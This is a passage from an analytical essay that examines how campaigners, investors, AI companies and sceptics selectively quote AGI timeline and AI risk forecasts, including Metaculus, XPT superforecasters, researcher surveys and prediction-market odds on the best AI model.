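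Colbourn conceded that Karnofsky's estimate translated into about 6 or 7 percent over ten years, but thought this was close enough to justify the same action. Someone working on a 2019 survey of AI researchers then reported a figure of about 8 percent by 2032. The 10 percent figure was therefore close to these estimates, but the claim of a consensus had little support. The post doesn't meet the test for selective citation, because Colbourn also told readers that most people in effective altruism emphasized medians between 2050 and 2060 more.

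In the same post, he also corrected his claim that most people in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, would put the probability of doom from AGI above 50 percent. After a commenter called this wrong, he replaced it with a survey's median estimate of 30 percent for existential risk from AI that doesn't do what its makers intended.

Colbourn's post of 5 January 2026 had "10% is _this year_!" in its title. Colbourn based the figure on a website that combines forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi into an 80 percent range for the arrival of AGI. The range began in 2027, which left roughly a 10 percent chance of an earlier date. In a footnote, Colbourn acknowledged that other forecasts would put the 10 percent date in 2027, but argued that this made the situation only slightly less urgent.

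That month the median on the strong AGI question was November 2033. Colbourn didn't give it, but he told readers that people usually quote medians and explained at length why he preferred the earlier 10 percent date. He was therefore open about his choice, even if readers could not see how many years earlier that date was than the median.

Colbourn's choice of sources was more selective. He did not define AGI, and he did not mention the XPT superforecasters, who had given it about a 1 percent chance of arriving by 2030, or the researcher survey's 10 percent chance that every occupation would be automated by 2037. Both figures had been public for at least two years and counted against an emergency in 2026. The post meets the test because of these omissions. Colbourn could have mentioned the superforecasters and argued, as 80,000 Hours does, that their forecasts were out of date because they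 predated ChatGPT.

In the replies, a commenter called fergusq raised the same problem as in the climate report, arguing that solving puzzles about pronouns or finishing an Atari game isn't dangerous, so a forecast of those abilities doesn't predict catastrophe. Colbourn agreed that he had left out a step and added to the text that AGI would automate AI research, improve itself rapidly and become superintelligent. He also pointed out that the criteria require a single unified system, which he took to imply broad ability.

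Fergusq replied that a company could train one neural network on the four tasks without making it good at anything else. Colbourn accepted this but noted that nobody seemed to be doing it. Converting a 10 percent chance of passing the tests into a chance of catastrophe also requires estimating how likely it is that such a system could take over AI research, and how likely disaster is after that. Even if both are probable, the result is below 10 percent.

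### PauseAI's timelines page

The group PauseAI campaigns for an international halt to developing the most powerful AI systems. Its undated web page *Timelines to AGI* covers how long people expect AGI or superintelligent AI to take. The only crowd forecast it lists is on the weak AGI question, with a 50 percent chance "by 2027". The page also gives ranges from Yoshua Bengio (2028 to 2043) and Geoffrey Hinton (2028 to 2053), who have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

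A median in 2027 matches Metaculus's median for the weak question since mid-2025. Over the same period, Metaculus's median for the strong question was about two and a half to six years later. The researchers' median of 2047 had been available since January 2024. PauseAI asked about AGI in general and answered with the easiest Metaculus question, so both omitted figures were comparable, and both gave later dates. This is a clearer case of selective citation than Leong's post, which at least gave the strong question's date.

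In PauseAI's favour, it labels the Metaculus question "weak" and gives Hinton's full range, which allows that AGI might be decades away. The group also says that past expert predictions about AI were too optimistic, presumably meaning that the predicted dates were too early.

PauseAI concludes that people should "act as if AGI could be developed in the next few months". None of its three figures makes AGI likely that soon. The group argues from precaution, because it thinks that human extinction is at stake and that important innovations could come at any time. Adding 2030 and 2047 to its list would not have changed this argument, so the selective citation gained PauseAI little except a more alarming first line.

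### 80,000 Hours and the later dates

80,000 Hours also wants more people to work on AI risk, but its 2025 review of expert forecasts gives the later figures a fair hearing. It compares five groups by the year in which each sees a 25 percent chance of AGI:

| Group | 25% chance of AGI by |
|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies, January 2025 | 2026 |
| Metaculus, January 2025 | 2027 |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | About 2029 |
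| AI researchers, 2023 | About 2032 |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 2047 |

80,000 Hours also lists weaknesses for every group, including the ones with early dates. It notes that company leaders have a reason to exaggerate and that Metaculus seems to attract people with an unusual interest in AI. The review concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, but that expert opinion can neither confirm it nor rule it out. The review doesn't meet the test for selective citation because it includes the contrary figures.

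Some of its presentation still favours early dates. A reader who remembers only the table will think the researchers' date was 2032, but their median, which the text also gives, was 2047. According to a graph caption, the mean Metaculus estimate "plummeted from 50 years to five years", but the text gives a median of 2031, then about six years away.

When 80,000 Hours added the two-year delay to the text in February 2026, it did not update the caption or table. Someone who read only those would have thought the median was five years away when it was about seven, and that the 25 percent date was 2027 when it was 2029. This was probably an oversight rather than an attempt to hide the delay, since the text disclosed it. Forecasters have since reversed the delay, so the old caption now makes AGI look further away than they expect.

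The organisation had been just as open about the delay in a podcast episode recorded on 29 January 2026. The host, Rob Wiblin, told listeners that the Metaculus date for strong AGI had slipped to November 2033, although this weakened the case for urgency that 80,000 Hours usually makes. But he called Metaculus a "prediction market", which could lead listeners to think that the forecasters had money at stake. He also preserved some of the urgency by arguing that even ten years would be an uncomfortably short time to prepare.

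The following month 80,000 Hours added an update to the written version, under a heading that called AGI timelines "suddenly very short again". The update cited new models and the changed views of AI experts, but no new Metaculus date. At the end of February the strong median was April 2033, only seven months earlier than the figure in the episode. The organisation had used Metaculus to show that timelines had lengthened, but left it out when it would have shown only a slight reversal. This meets the test, though the update also warned that the renewed excitement was probably overdone.

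Wiblin returned to the subject in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode recorded on 3 July 2026, and sorted the year's evidence by whether it pointed to earlier or later dates. He thought the sudden usefulness of AI agents and the growth in AI companies' revenue pointed to earlier dates, while AI's continued poor performance at messy real-world jobs, such as running a shop, pointed to later ones. He also partly withdrew his January argument about the cost of longer thinking times, after Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that on one set of tasks the cost of using AI had stayed at about 3 percent of the cost of hiring a person.

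Wiblin thought his own timelines had shortened by about one year overall, while the Metaculus median moved three years earlier between January and mid-2026. He nevertheless ended the episode by supporting limits on the most dangerous AI research. In 2023, he had declined to sign an open letter calling for a pause.

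## How investors, accelerationists and AI companies quote crowd forecasts

Like campaigners, investors in AI can use an early date for AGI, because it gives their clients a reason to buy now. A late date is more useful to officials who oppose restrictions on AI. AI companies can also quote betting odds on which of them has the best model.

### ARK Invest's chart

ARK Invest, Cathie Wood's American fund management firm, buys shares in companies that it expects to profit from new technology. Its annual research report, *Big Ideas 2024* (2024), has a chart of Metaculus data titled "AI Is Accelerating Faster Than Forecasters Anticipated". The chart shows how many years forecasters expected to wait for a general AI system. The average expected wait was 80 years before OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, then fell to 50, 34, 18 and finally 8 years. Labels along the line mark events such as the launches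 of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

All of these numbers except the first, 80 years, roughly match other readings of the strong AGI question, including those from 80,000 Hours and The Decoder. The 80-year figure is less secure. Metaculus opened the strong question in August 2020, a few months after GPT-3 was announced, so there were no earlier forecasts on it to average. ARK says in a footnote that it derived part of the line from forecasts for "a weaker benchmark", presumably the weak AGI question. In early 2020, forecasts on that question pointed to 2050, only 30 years away, and according to The Decoder it began with about 20 forecasters. ARK doesn't explain in the footnote how 30 years became 80. Without the 80-year figure, the wait shrank to about a sixth of its original length instead of a tenth, which is still a large drop.

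From early 2024 the chart has two projections. The first, "If forecast is well-tuned", assumes that the crowd's current date is about right. The wait then shrinks by one year each year, and general AI arrives around the start of 2032. The second, "If forecast error continues", assumes that AI will keep surprising forecasters, who will keep moving their date earlier, so general AI arrives sooner.

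"Error" is a questionable word here because the question had not resolved and no forecast on it had yet been proved wrong. Forecasters had changed their predicted dates, but the old ones were mistaken only if the new dates were closer to the truth.

There is still a reasonable argument for the second projection. Let *P*ₜ be the probability that a rational forecaster gives at time *t* to AGI arriving before some fixed date. Then

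E(*P*ₜ₊₁ | everything known at *t*) = *P*ₜ.

A forecaster who expects to raise the probability next year should raise it today. If a crowd keeps revising in the same direction, it may be reacting too slowly, and a reader could forecast better by moving further in that direction. But ARK's chart has only a few steps, and the largest falls came during one burst of progress in language models. Forecasters who took several months to absorb a single big surprise would produce much the same pattern as forecasters with a lasting bias.

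The second projection also depends on how the error "continues", and ARK gives no formula on the chart. Between August 2020 and January 2024, the wait fell from 50 years to 8, about 12 years per year. At that pace, it would have reached zero before the end of 2024. If the wait instead kept shrinking by the same proportion, it would halve about every fifteen months and reach one year in late 2027. This second reading seems closer to what ARK had in mind, since the chart has a logarithmic scale, on which a steady proportional fall is a straight line.

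The later Metaculus readings can be compared with both assumptions. The table gives the wait in years, to the nearest half-year.

| When read | If the 2024 date was right | If the wait kept halving | Actual wait on the strong question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 7 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| January 2026 | 6 | 2.5 | 8 |
| After 10 November 2026 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Two years after ARK published the chart, the forecast wait was as long as it had been at the start, so the "error" had stopped and partly reversed. The wait then fell by more than half in under a year. The second projection would have looked like a failure in January 2026, but the latest forecast lies between the two projections.

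#### One series for two arguments

ARK placed the chart in a section that argues for buying technology shares. ARK forecast that the market value of "disruptive innovation", a category that includes AI, robotics and cryptocurrencies, could grow from $19 trillion to about $220 trillion by 2030, with returns of more than 40 percent a year. It didn't calculate these figures from the Metaculus data in the chart, which mainly makes rapid change look plausible.

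A campaigner for AI regulation could use the same chart to argue that if AI keeps arriving earlier than forecasters expect, governments have less time than the crowd's date suggests. Leong's remark about a fire alarm relied on the same fall in the Metaculus dates.

Both arguments need premises that Metaculus doesn't supply. The campaigner has to show that a system able to pass the four tests would be dangerous, and ARK that it would enrich shareholders. On the first projection, general AI arrives about two years after the date by which ARK expects the $220 trillion, so the gains would have to come from lesser systems or from investors paying in advance for general AI.

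ARK described the question better than many people who cite it. Its footnote mentions the two-hour Turing test, the exam questions and the model car, and omits only the programming test. But the chart's title refers to forecasters in general, and the XPT superforecasters had given AGI only about a 1 percent chance by 2030. Their forecasts had been public since 2023 and were evidence against a transformation by the end of the decade, so the chart meets the test for selective citation.

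In the survey of AI researchers published that month, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 15 years later than ARK's date. But it was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, which supports the chart's title.

The claim lost detail as others repeated it. CMC Markets' *ARK Invest’s Big Ideas for 2024*, a broker's summary, says that AI is accelerating faster than forecasters anticipated, in a sentence that doesn't identify them. *8 big claims in Cathie Wood's ARK Invest outlook*, from the investment research firm Morningstar, is more sceptical of the report as a whole. It advises readers to take ARK's ideas with "a bigger grain of salt" and notes that some ARK funds were among the past decade's worst performers.

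ARK has kept AI at the centre of its case. In *Big Ideas Great Acceleration*, ARK Invest's video about the 2026 edition, chief futurist Brett Winton calls AI "the central dynamo" that speeds up the other technologies. Winton also wrote the 2024 section that contained the chart.

### Did GPT-5 prove the forecasts wrong?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people found it a smaller advance than they had hoped. That weekend David Sacks, a technology investor who advised the White House on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) described the post as widely discussed. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote around the same time that the notion of imminent AGI was "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

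Neither statement cited a crowd forecast, so neither is a case of selective citation. But the crowd's figures help show how much GPT-5 could have disproved. In about August 2025 the median on the strong question was August 2033, and no event in 2025 could prove that forecast wrong. The median on the weak question in July was May 2027, which was still almost two years away.

A disappointing model can make early AGI less likely without ruling it out. The crowd had already pushed its median date for strong AGI back by two years since the start of 2025. Krishnan could have cited that delay to support the milder claim that AGI looked less imminent than it had in January, but he would then have had to tell people that forecasters still expected it in about eight years.

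Hardly anyone's central forecast had been AGI by the summer of 2025, so Krishnan's claim was fair against very few people. On 31 August Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "powerful AI" was still on track to be buildable by the end of 2026. That was one of the earliest dates being forecast, and it was sixteen months away.

Sacks was arguing about who would control AI, not about dates. The Marginal Revolution post *David Sacks is correct* reproduces his full text. He wrote that doomers had expected the leading model to improve itself, leave its competitors behind and quickly become superintelligent. Instead, he said, the best models had similar benchmark scores, companies kept overtaking each other, and models were developing different strengths. He concluded that power over AI would probably be spread among many companies and users.

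The Metaculus medians don't directly show whether one company will dominate, since AGI could arrive in 2033 with one company far ahead or with five close together. The competition Sacks described is evidence against the idea that one company was already pulling far ahead. It is weaker evidence about what would happen once AI could do most AI research, because AI could not yet do that in 2025. Sacks also acknowledged that the situation could change.

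Marginal Revolution agreed with Sacks but extended the point to optimists, writing that GPT-5 counted against both destructive and utopian scenarios. On that view, GPT-5 would be awkward for ARK as well as for campaigners who warn of catastrophe.

These two statements do not show whether accelerationists tend to quote markets or superforecasters, and the evidence here is too limited to say how often they quote either. The XPT superforecasters' late dates would suit someone who thinks regulation is premature, while someone who wants faster development to bring the benefits sooner might prefer the Metaculus date. But a forecast's usefulness to a group is not evidence that its members quote it.

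### Odds on the "best AI model"

Each month Polymarket offers contracts on which company will have the best AI model at month's end. In October 2026, the Taiwanese news report *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) listed the odds as 70 percent for Google, 23 percent for Anthropic and less than 1 percent for OpenAI. According to 吳, these odds reflected how strong traders thought the companies were at developing AI.

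Polymarket settles the contract on the much narrower question of which company's model is first on the text leaderboard of Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the one they prefer. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026), a guide for traders, warns that first place doesn't mean a model is the best for every task, and that Arena's separate coding rankings don't affect the result.

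Arena turns the votes into scores. Leaving ties aside, a model with score *s*₁ should beat a model with score *s*₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*s*₂ − *s*₁)/400)).

On 24 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,539 points, and Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,528. By this formula, people would prefer Carbon's answer about 51.6 percent of the time. Both models belong to Google, but if a competitor had made Argon, people who bet on Google would still have been paid in full despite the tiny lead.

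The odds therefore measure a company's chance of finishing first and are a poor guide to how far behind the others are. A company that always came a close second would have odds near zero. Google's price that day implied a probability of 97.25 percent, but with less than a week to go, traders were mostly betting that the current leaderboard would hold.

#### How the same month can have different winners

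The contract rules mattered in August 2025. AI Safety Newsletter's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5* reports that GPT-5 was first on Arena's text leaderboard at its release. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page also ranks it first among the 136 models then in the broad capability index, with 150 points to 145 for Google's June model. DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* (2026) records that OpenAI's odds on Polymarket reached 73 percent in mid-August. But the contract resolved in Google's favor, and the top model on Kalshi was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

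A setting on the leaderboard probably contributed. Arena can adjust its scores for "style", mainly by giving models less credit for long or heavily formatted answers. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* required this adjustment to be off, while its contract for the following month, *Which company has top AI model end of September?*, required it to be on. Different companies could therefore count as the best on the same day under two contracts with almost the same title.

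Kalshi's monthly contracts name particular models instead of companies. In September 2026 Anthropic won on Polymarket, but every Kalshi contract lost because none named the leading model. The same thing happened in July. Kalshi also checks the leaderboard two hours before Polymarket and breaks ties differently.

In another Kalshi market, traders bet on which company will lead in coding at the end of 2026, as measured by LiveBench, a set of automatically scored tests. In late August they gave Anthropic a nearly 60 percent chance, as 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reported. A panel of eight experts gave OpenAI 36.7 percent and Anthropic 35 percent. The panel also gave a 9.5 percent chance to a win by a company without a contract, in which case all nine listed contracts would lose.

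The two crowds' forecasts used the same definition and deadline and were read on the same date, but a supporter of Anthropic could still quote the traders and a supporter of OpenAI could quote the experts. The experts favoured OpenAI so slightly, however, that quoting them without the percentages would be misleading.

Reporting the October odds as a judgement of companies' strength in AI is the same kind of mistake the climate report made when it presented a narrow Metaculus question as a forecast about "all relevant tasks". 吳 reported the odds and the closing date but not the leaderboard, so readers could not notice the difference.

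### What AI companies quote

Kalshi, which runs prediction markets, makes the most enthusiastic documented use of these odds. In PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football*, Kalshi spokesperson Jack Such calls its markets "a source of truth", including on AI progress, and names Google's Gemini as the favourite for the best AI of 2025. Kalshi benefits when people trade on its site, and business was growing. *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025) put trading on AI across prediction markets at around $20 million in August 2025.

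There is much less evidence of AI companies quoting odds on their own models. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has used Polymarket in its marketing, but to advertise a product feature. Jakobson's *Elon Musk’s Grok 4 Demo Taps Polymarket for Prediction Data* describes a demonstration in which Grok 4 drew on the site's data about baseball's World Series. The demonstration made no claim about Grok's place among AI models. This one example does not show that companies avoid quoting favourable odds or that they often quote them.

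If an AI company quoted prediction-market odds on its own models, readers would have an unusual reason for caution. The company decides when to release a model, so it has some control over whether it leads a leaderboard at the end of a month. Its staff may also know about a release before traders do. Drew writes in *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets* that companies have been trying to stop employees from betting with confidential information. Such bets could make the odds more accurate, but a company that quoted those odds might be presenting its own employees' knowledge as the opinion of outsiders.

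Company leaders have often given their own dates for the arrival of AGI. *The case for AGI by 2030* includes two from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In 2023 he said that within two or three years an AI might seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. In early 2025 he wrote that AI would resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". The two statements concern different abilities, so the later date alone doesn't show that he had changed his mind.

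Neither statement relies on a crowd forecast. At the start of 2025, Metaculus's median for strong AGI was July 2031, so the crowd saw a less than 50% chance that AI would pass the question's four tests by the end of 2030. The weak question's median of December 2026 would have appeared to support Amodei's date, but passing that question's short tests requires far less ability than a "country of geniuses" would have.

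When an executive gives their own date, listeners at least know whose opinion it is and can allow for the speaker's interest in raising money. They can also allow for what the executive may know about unreleased models, which the Metaculus crowd mostly can't see. For someone deciding whether to believe Amodei, the accuracy of executives' past predictions matters more than whether a crowd agreed with him.

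## How critics and sceptics quote crowd forecasts

People who doubt that AGI is near or dangerous can best support their view with a late date or a small probability. They can find both in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), where superforecasters expected slower progress and less danger from AI than experts did. Some critics quote such figures, while others argue that nobody can put a meaningful number on such events.

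### How the XPT produced its figures

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters. The rest were experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear war, climate change or existential risk in general. The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

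Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes a forecasting exercise with four stages in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their answers. The organisers next combined superforecasters and experts in mixed teams, and in the last stage each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage.

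The organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 to reward accuracy on short-term questions. Because a bonus in 2100 would motivate nobody, on the distant questions they asked participants to predict what other superforecasters and experts would say, and rewarded those who came closest. Karger's team had tested this method on members of the public with short-term questions, and it worked about as well as paying for accuracy. But the headline figures on extinction are participants' own beliefs, and they received no reward for the accuracy of those.

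In the tournament, extinction meant that AI left fewer than 5,000 people alive, and catastrophe meant that AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives each group's median probability. The last row comes from a survey after the tournament.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
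| Humans go extinct from any cause, assuming AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

A sceptic can truthfully report that superforecasters put the chance of AI wiping out humanity below half a percent, while a campaigner can cite the same tournament to say that AI experts see a 12 percent chance of an AI catastrophe. The second figure is about 32 times the first. Switching from superforecasters to experts raises the estimate roughly eightfold, and switching from extinction to catastrophe raises it roughly fourfold again.

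The figures are easy to confuse even without a motive to misquote them. Karger gave the correct medians for extinction from AI early in the interview, but later recalled them as 1 percent and 6 percent, which were the medians for extinction from all causes.

Someone who quotes the superforecasters' figure of 0.38 percent as a reason to ignore AI draws a conclusion that the superforecasters did not. They considered AI the largest single extinction risk, about five times as large as nuclear war. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 for preventing such disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share. In a world of eight billion people, a 0.38 percent chance of extinction amounts to an average of about 30 million deaths.

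The experts' higher figures also need a caveat, because people who already worried about AI may have been more likely to sign up and stay. Karger calls the participants a "convenience sample" of people willing to spend four months on the project. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and that about half the experts had dropped out.

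It is unclear whether superforecasters or experts deserve more trust. Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk, and superforecasters were better at this than experts. But their advantage came from predicting fellow superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute later scored the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* and found no link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

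In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion did little to change either side's views. They suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views because a wrong forecast for 2100 would not embarrass them soon. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were.

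In a follow-up study, the institute brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate. The sceptics put the risk from AI by 2100 at 0.1 percent, and the worried group put it at 25 percent. For a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics' figure rose to 30 percent and the worried group's to 40 percent. As Rodriguez and Harris explain in the interview, much of the disagreement was about when AI would become dangerous. A critic who quotes only the 0.1 percent makes these sceptics seem far less worried than they were.

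#### A choice of dates

The XPT superforecasters also gave very different answers about when advanced AI would arrive, depending on what they were asked. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up these results with the institute, reports four of them:

| Event | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| One system passes four tests, including a two-hour Turing test | Even chance by 2060 | Even chance by 2046 |
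| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 | 45.5% by 2050, 85% by 2100 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or transforms the world as profoundly | 13% by 2070 | 25% by 2070 |
| "Transformative AI": world output in one year is more than 15% above its previous peak | 3.8% by 2070 | 16% by 2070 |

A sceptic could quote the superforecasters' 3.8 percent chance by 2070, and an opponent could quote their even chance by 2060. Much of the difference comes from the definitions, because a system could pass the four tests in the second forecast long before it made the world economy grow as fast as the first requires.

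They may not explain all of it. The superforecasters also predicted things like the future price of computing power. When the institute put those predictions into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, the model gave about a 35 percent chance that enough computing power for transformative AI would be available by 2070. The superforecasters may have doubted Cotra's assumptions about how much computing power is enough, thought that other obstacles would remain, or not noticed what their own predictions implied.

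The samples were also small. Fewer than 35 superforecasters and only nine AI specialists answered the question about the four tests.

### "Closer to 50 or 100 years"

In April 2025 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030. One of the writer's reasons was that most AI experts and superforecasters give answers "closer to 50 or 100 years than 5 or 10 years". This range probably comes from two dates that a critic quoted the same month in a discussion of Benjamin Todd's article *The case for AGI by 2030*. The critic gave 2081 as the superforecasters' median for AGI and 2116 as the experts' median for the automation of all jobs.

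Both dates have a basis. The second is the later of the two medians in the 2023 researcher survey. The first roughly fits the XPT question about Bostrom, since a straight line between the superforecasters' answers for 2050 and 2100 reaches 50 percent in about 2077. But both sources also contain earlier dates:

| Group and event | Median | Wait from April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, every occupation automated | 2116 | 91 years |
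| XPT superforecasters, Bostrom affirms AGI | About 2077 | 52 years |
| XPT superforecasters, four tests | 2060 | 35 years |
| AI researchers, machines better at every task | 2047 | 22 years |
| XPT experts, four tests | 2046 | 21 years |

The claim holds for superforecasters on both questions. For experts, it depends on which question the writer chooses, because a wait of 21 or 22 years is closer to ten years than to fifty.

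The post's prediction would come true even if AGI arrived as early as 2047. The forecasts that count against it are those for AGI by about 2030. Samotsvety had put that chance at 31 percent, the researchers had given a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and the Metaculus median at the start of 2025 was July 2031. The post mentioned none of these, so it meets the test for selective citation. It also omitted the best evidence for its prediction, the superforecasters' 1 percent chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030, which is more directly relevant than a median fifty years away.

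The post also said that most AI experts doubt that scaling up large language models could lead to AGI, citing a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society. Of the 475 respondents, about a fifth of whom were students, 76 percent thought that scaling up "current AI approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. The post reported this fairly, but the result doesn't include a date for AGI.

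A researcher who shared these doubts about language models replied that a new approach might go from obscure papers to huge investment in as little as five years. The researcher also cited two prominent critics of language models, Yann LeCun and François Chollet. LeCun expected human-level AI to take "several years if not a decade", possibly much longer, and Chollet expected it between 2038 and 2048. The post's author had recommended both men as well-informed critics, but neither expected it to take fifty years.

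### Todd's reply about the superforecasters

Todd told the critic who had quoted the dates 2081 and 2116 that he gave the superforecasters' date little weight. They had made their forecasts in 2022, before ChatGPT shortened many people's timelines. He added that they had been very wrong about computing power, seemed to know little about AI, and had earned their reputation by forecasting short-term political questions.

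Some of this is well founded. The XPT closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, while the experts predicted $65 million. GPT-4 seems to have cost around $60 million.

But the age of the forecasts doesn't explain why the superforecasters gave later dates than other people did at the time. On the day the XPT closed, the median on Metaculus's strong question was 2040, twenty years before the superforecasters' date, and neither group had seen ChatGPT. The superforecasters' later date was also for what was probably an easier set of tests, because the XPT replaced the model car in Metaculus's definition with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Todd's review of expert forecasts for 80,000 Hours treats the two definitions as the same.

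Sceptics can now also cite the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP superforecasters, whose median forecast for AGI in spring 2026 was 2047, assuming it arrives this century. LEAP and the XPT define AGI differently, so comparing their dates doesn't show how much superforecasters have changed their minds. But Todd's point about ChatGPT doesn't apply to the LEAP forecast, which was made more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

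Todd's objection about short-term political questions also applies to forecasts that support an early date. In the review, he says that Metaculus and Samotsvety also earned their reputations on near-term events and might do worse on a distant, unfamiliar one. Other groups besides superforecasters have made bad predictions about AI too. In 2022 the surveyed researchers thought AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027, and Todd says company leaders have been too optimistic in the past.

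If Todd applied his objections evenly, they would count against every group. He accepts this in the review, where he calls none of the forecasts especially reliable and prefers to reason from the evidence about AI progress itself. But his short reply could give readers the impression that the superforecasters were unusually unreliable. A commenter accused him of playing down expert opinion when it challenged his thesis and playing it up when it helped, noting that his article opened with dates given by three company leaders. In response to a similar complaint, Todd said that he was critical of those dates and that his argument did not rest on them.

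### A later date from the same survey

A forum post from January 2025 argued that experts' timelines are longer than people usually hear. It reproduced Tom Adamczewski's analysis of the surveys of AI researchers. Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks with those about occupations and concluded that the median expert gave full automation a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103.

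The answers about tasks alone give a 50 percent chance by 2047, but including the answers about occupations lowers the chance by about that date to 20 percent. Combining the two questions is reasonable because they ought to have similar answers. But a figure midway between two conflicting answers may not describe what any of the researchers believe. Adamczewski himself noted that no expert had directly answered a question about 2048 or 2103.

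The post was more helpful than most. It reported that the middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1 to 60 percent for automation by 2048, and it passed on Adamczewski's advice to quote two points on the distribution instead of a single year. His shortest suggested summary is less helpful. It says that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103, which leaves out the one-in-five chance, most important to anyone deciding whether to prepare now, that it comes sooner.

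A commenter noticed that at least a quarter of the experts appeared to be 100 percent sure of automation by 2103, and doubted that they were really experts. The person who posted the analysis agreed that they were overconfident. Their overconfidence also weakens the post's case, which relied on the same people.

The poster also offered to bet $10,000 that a Metaculus question on superintelligent AI would not resolve by the end of 2028, and suspected that people declined because they did not believe in short timelines. But people who expect superintelligence to end in disaster may also decline because they doubt they could collect or enjoy their winnings. If they think there is an 80 percent chance of being paid after winning, they must believe superintelligence is at least 56 percent likely by the deadline to expect to break even. Many people who worry about AI in the next few years would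 put the chance lower than that.

### Critics who reject the numbers altogether

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no accepted theory for calculating its probability, so the estimates are personal judgements expressed as numbers.

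The XPT offers some support for this. Superforecasters and experts agreed on a probability of about 0.004 percent for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where scientists can estimate how often disasters occur. For extinction from AI, the experts' probability was eight times the superforecasters'.

A good forecasting record does little to settle such a disagreement. Suppose one person gives an event a 3 percent chance, another gives it 0.38 percent, and it does not happen. Their Brier scores are 0.0009 and 0.000014. One forecast was about eight times the other, but the scores are so close that luck on a few other questions would hide the difference. It would take hundreds of comparable events to tell which forecaster was better at judging small risks.

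Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies as much to the superforecasters' 0.38 percent as to the experts' 3 percent. A critic who accepts it can still argue that surveys probably overstate the danger, because worried people are more willing to answer them. But the critic can't then present 0.38 percent as the real risk, or treat the absence of a reliable number as evidence that the danger is small.

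Readers can most easily judge whether people keep to such a rule when those people state it before they know which side a result favours. One XPT participant did so in a blog's comments. The participant, who was sceptical about both existential risk and forecasting tournaments and had stopped taking part early on, questioned the XPT's value before reading the blogger's article about the results. The superforecasters' low figures would have supported the participant's view of the risk.

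Other critics apply their standards less evenly. In the discussion of Todd's article, a commenter wanted people to stop citing Metaculus "for anything", because nobody can make money there and it is not a real prediction market. The second point is correct. But requiring forecasts to have money behind them would also rule out the XPT's headline figures on extinction and most of the late dates that sceptics quote, including the 2116 date from the researcher survey.

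Another forum user applied an objection to only one of the XPT's groups. The organisers had shown participants seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were exactly 5 percent. The user suspected that the experts had stayed close to that number, while superforecasters were better at resisting its influence. This is possible, but the user offered no direct evidence that the list affected one group more than the other. A participant who had put the risk of extinction at 22 percent suspected instead that people had avoided going above the highest published estimates for fear of seeming extreme. If so, the list may have lowered some estimates.

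### The delay of 2025

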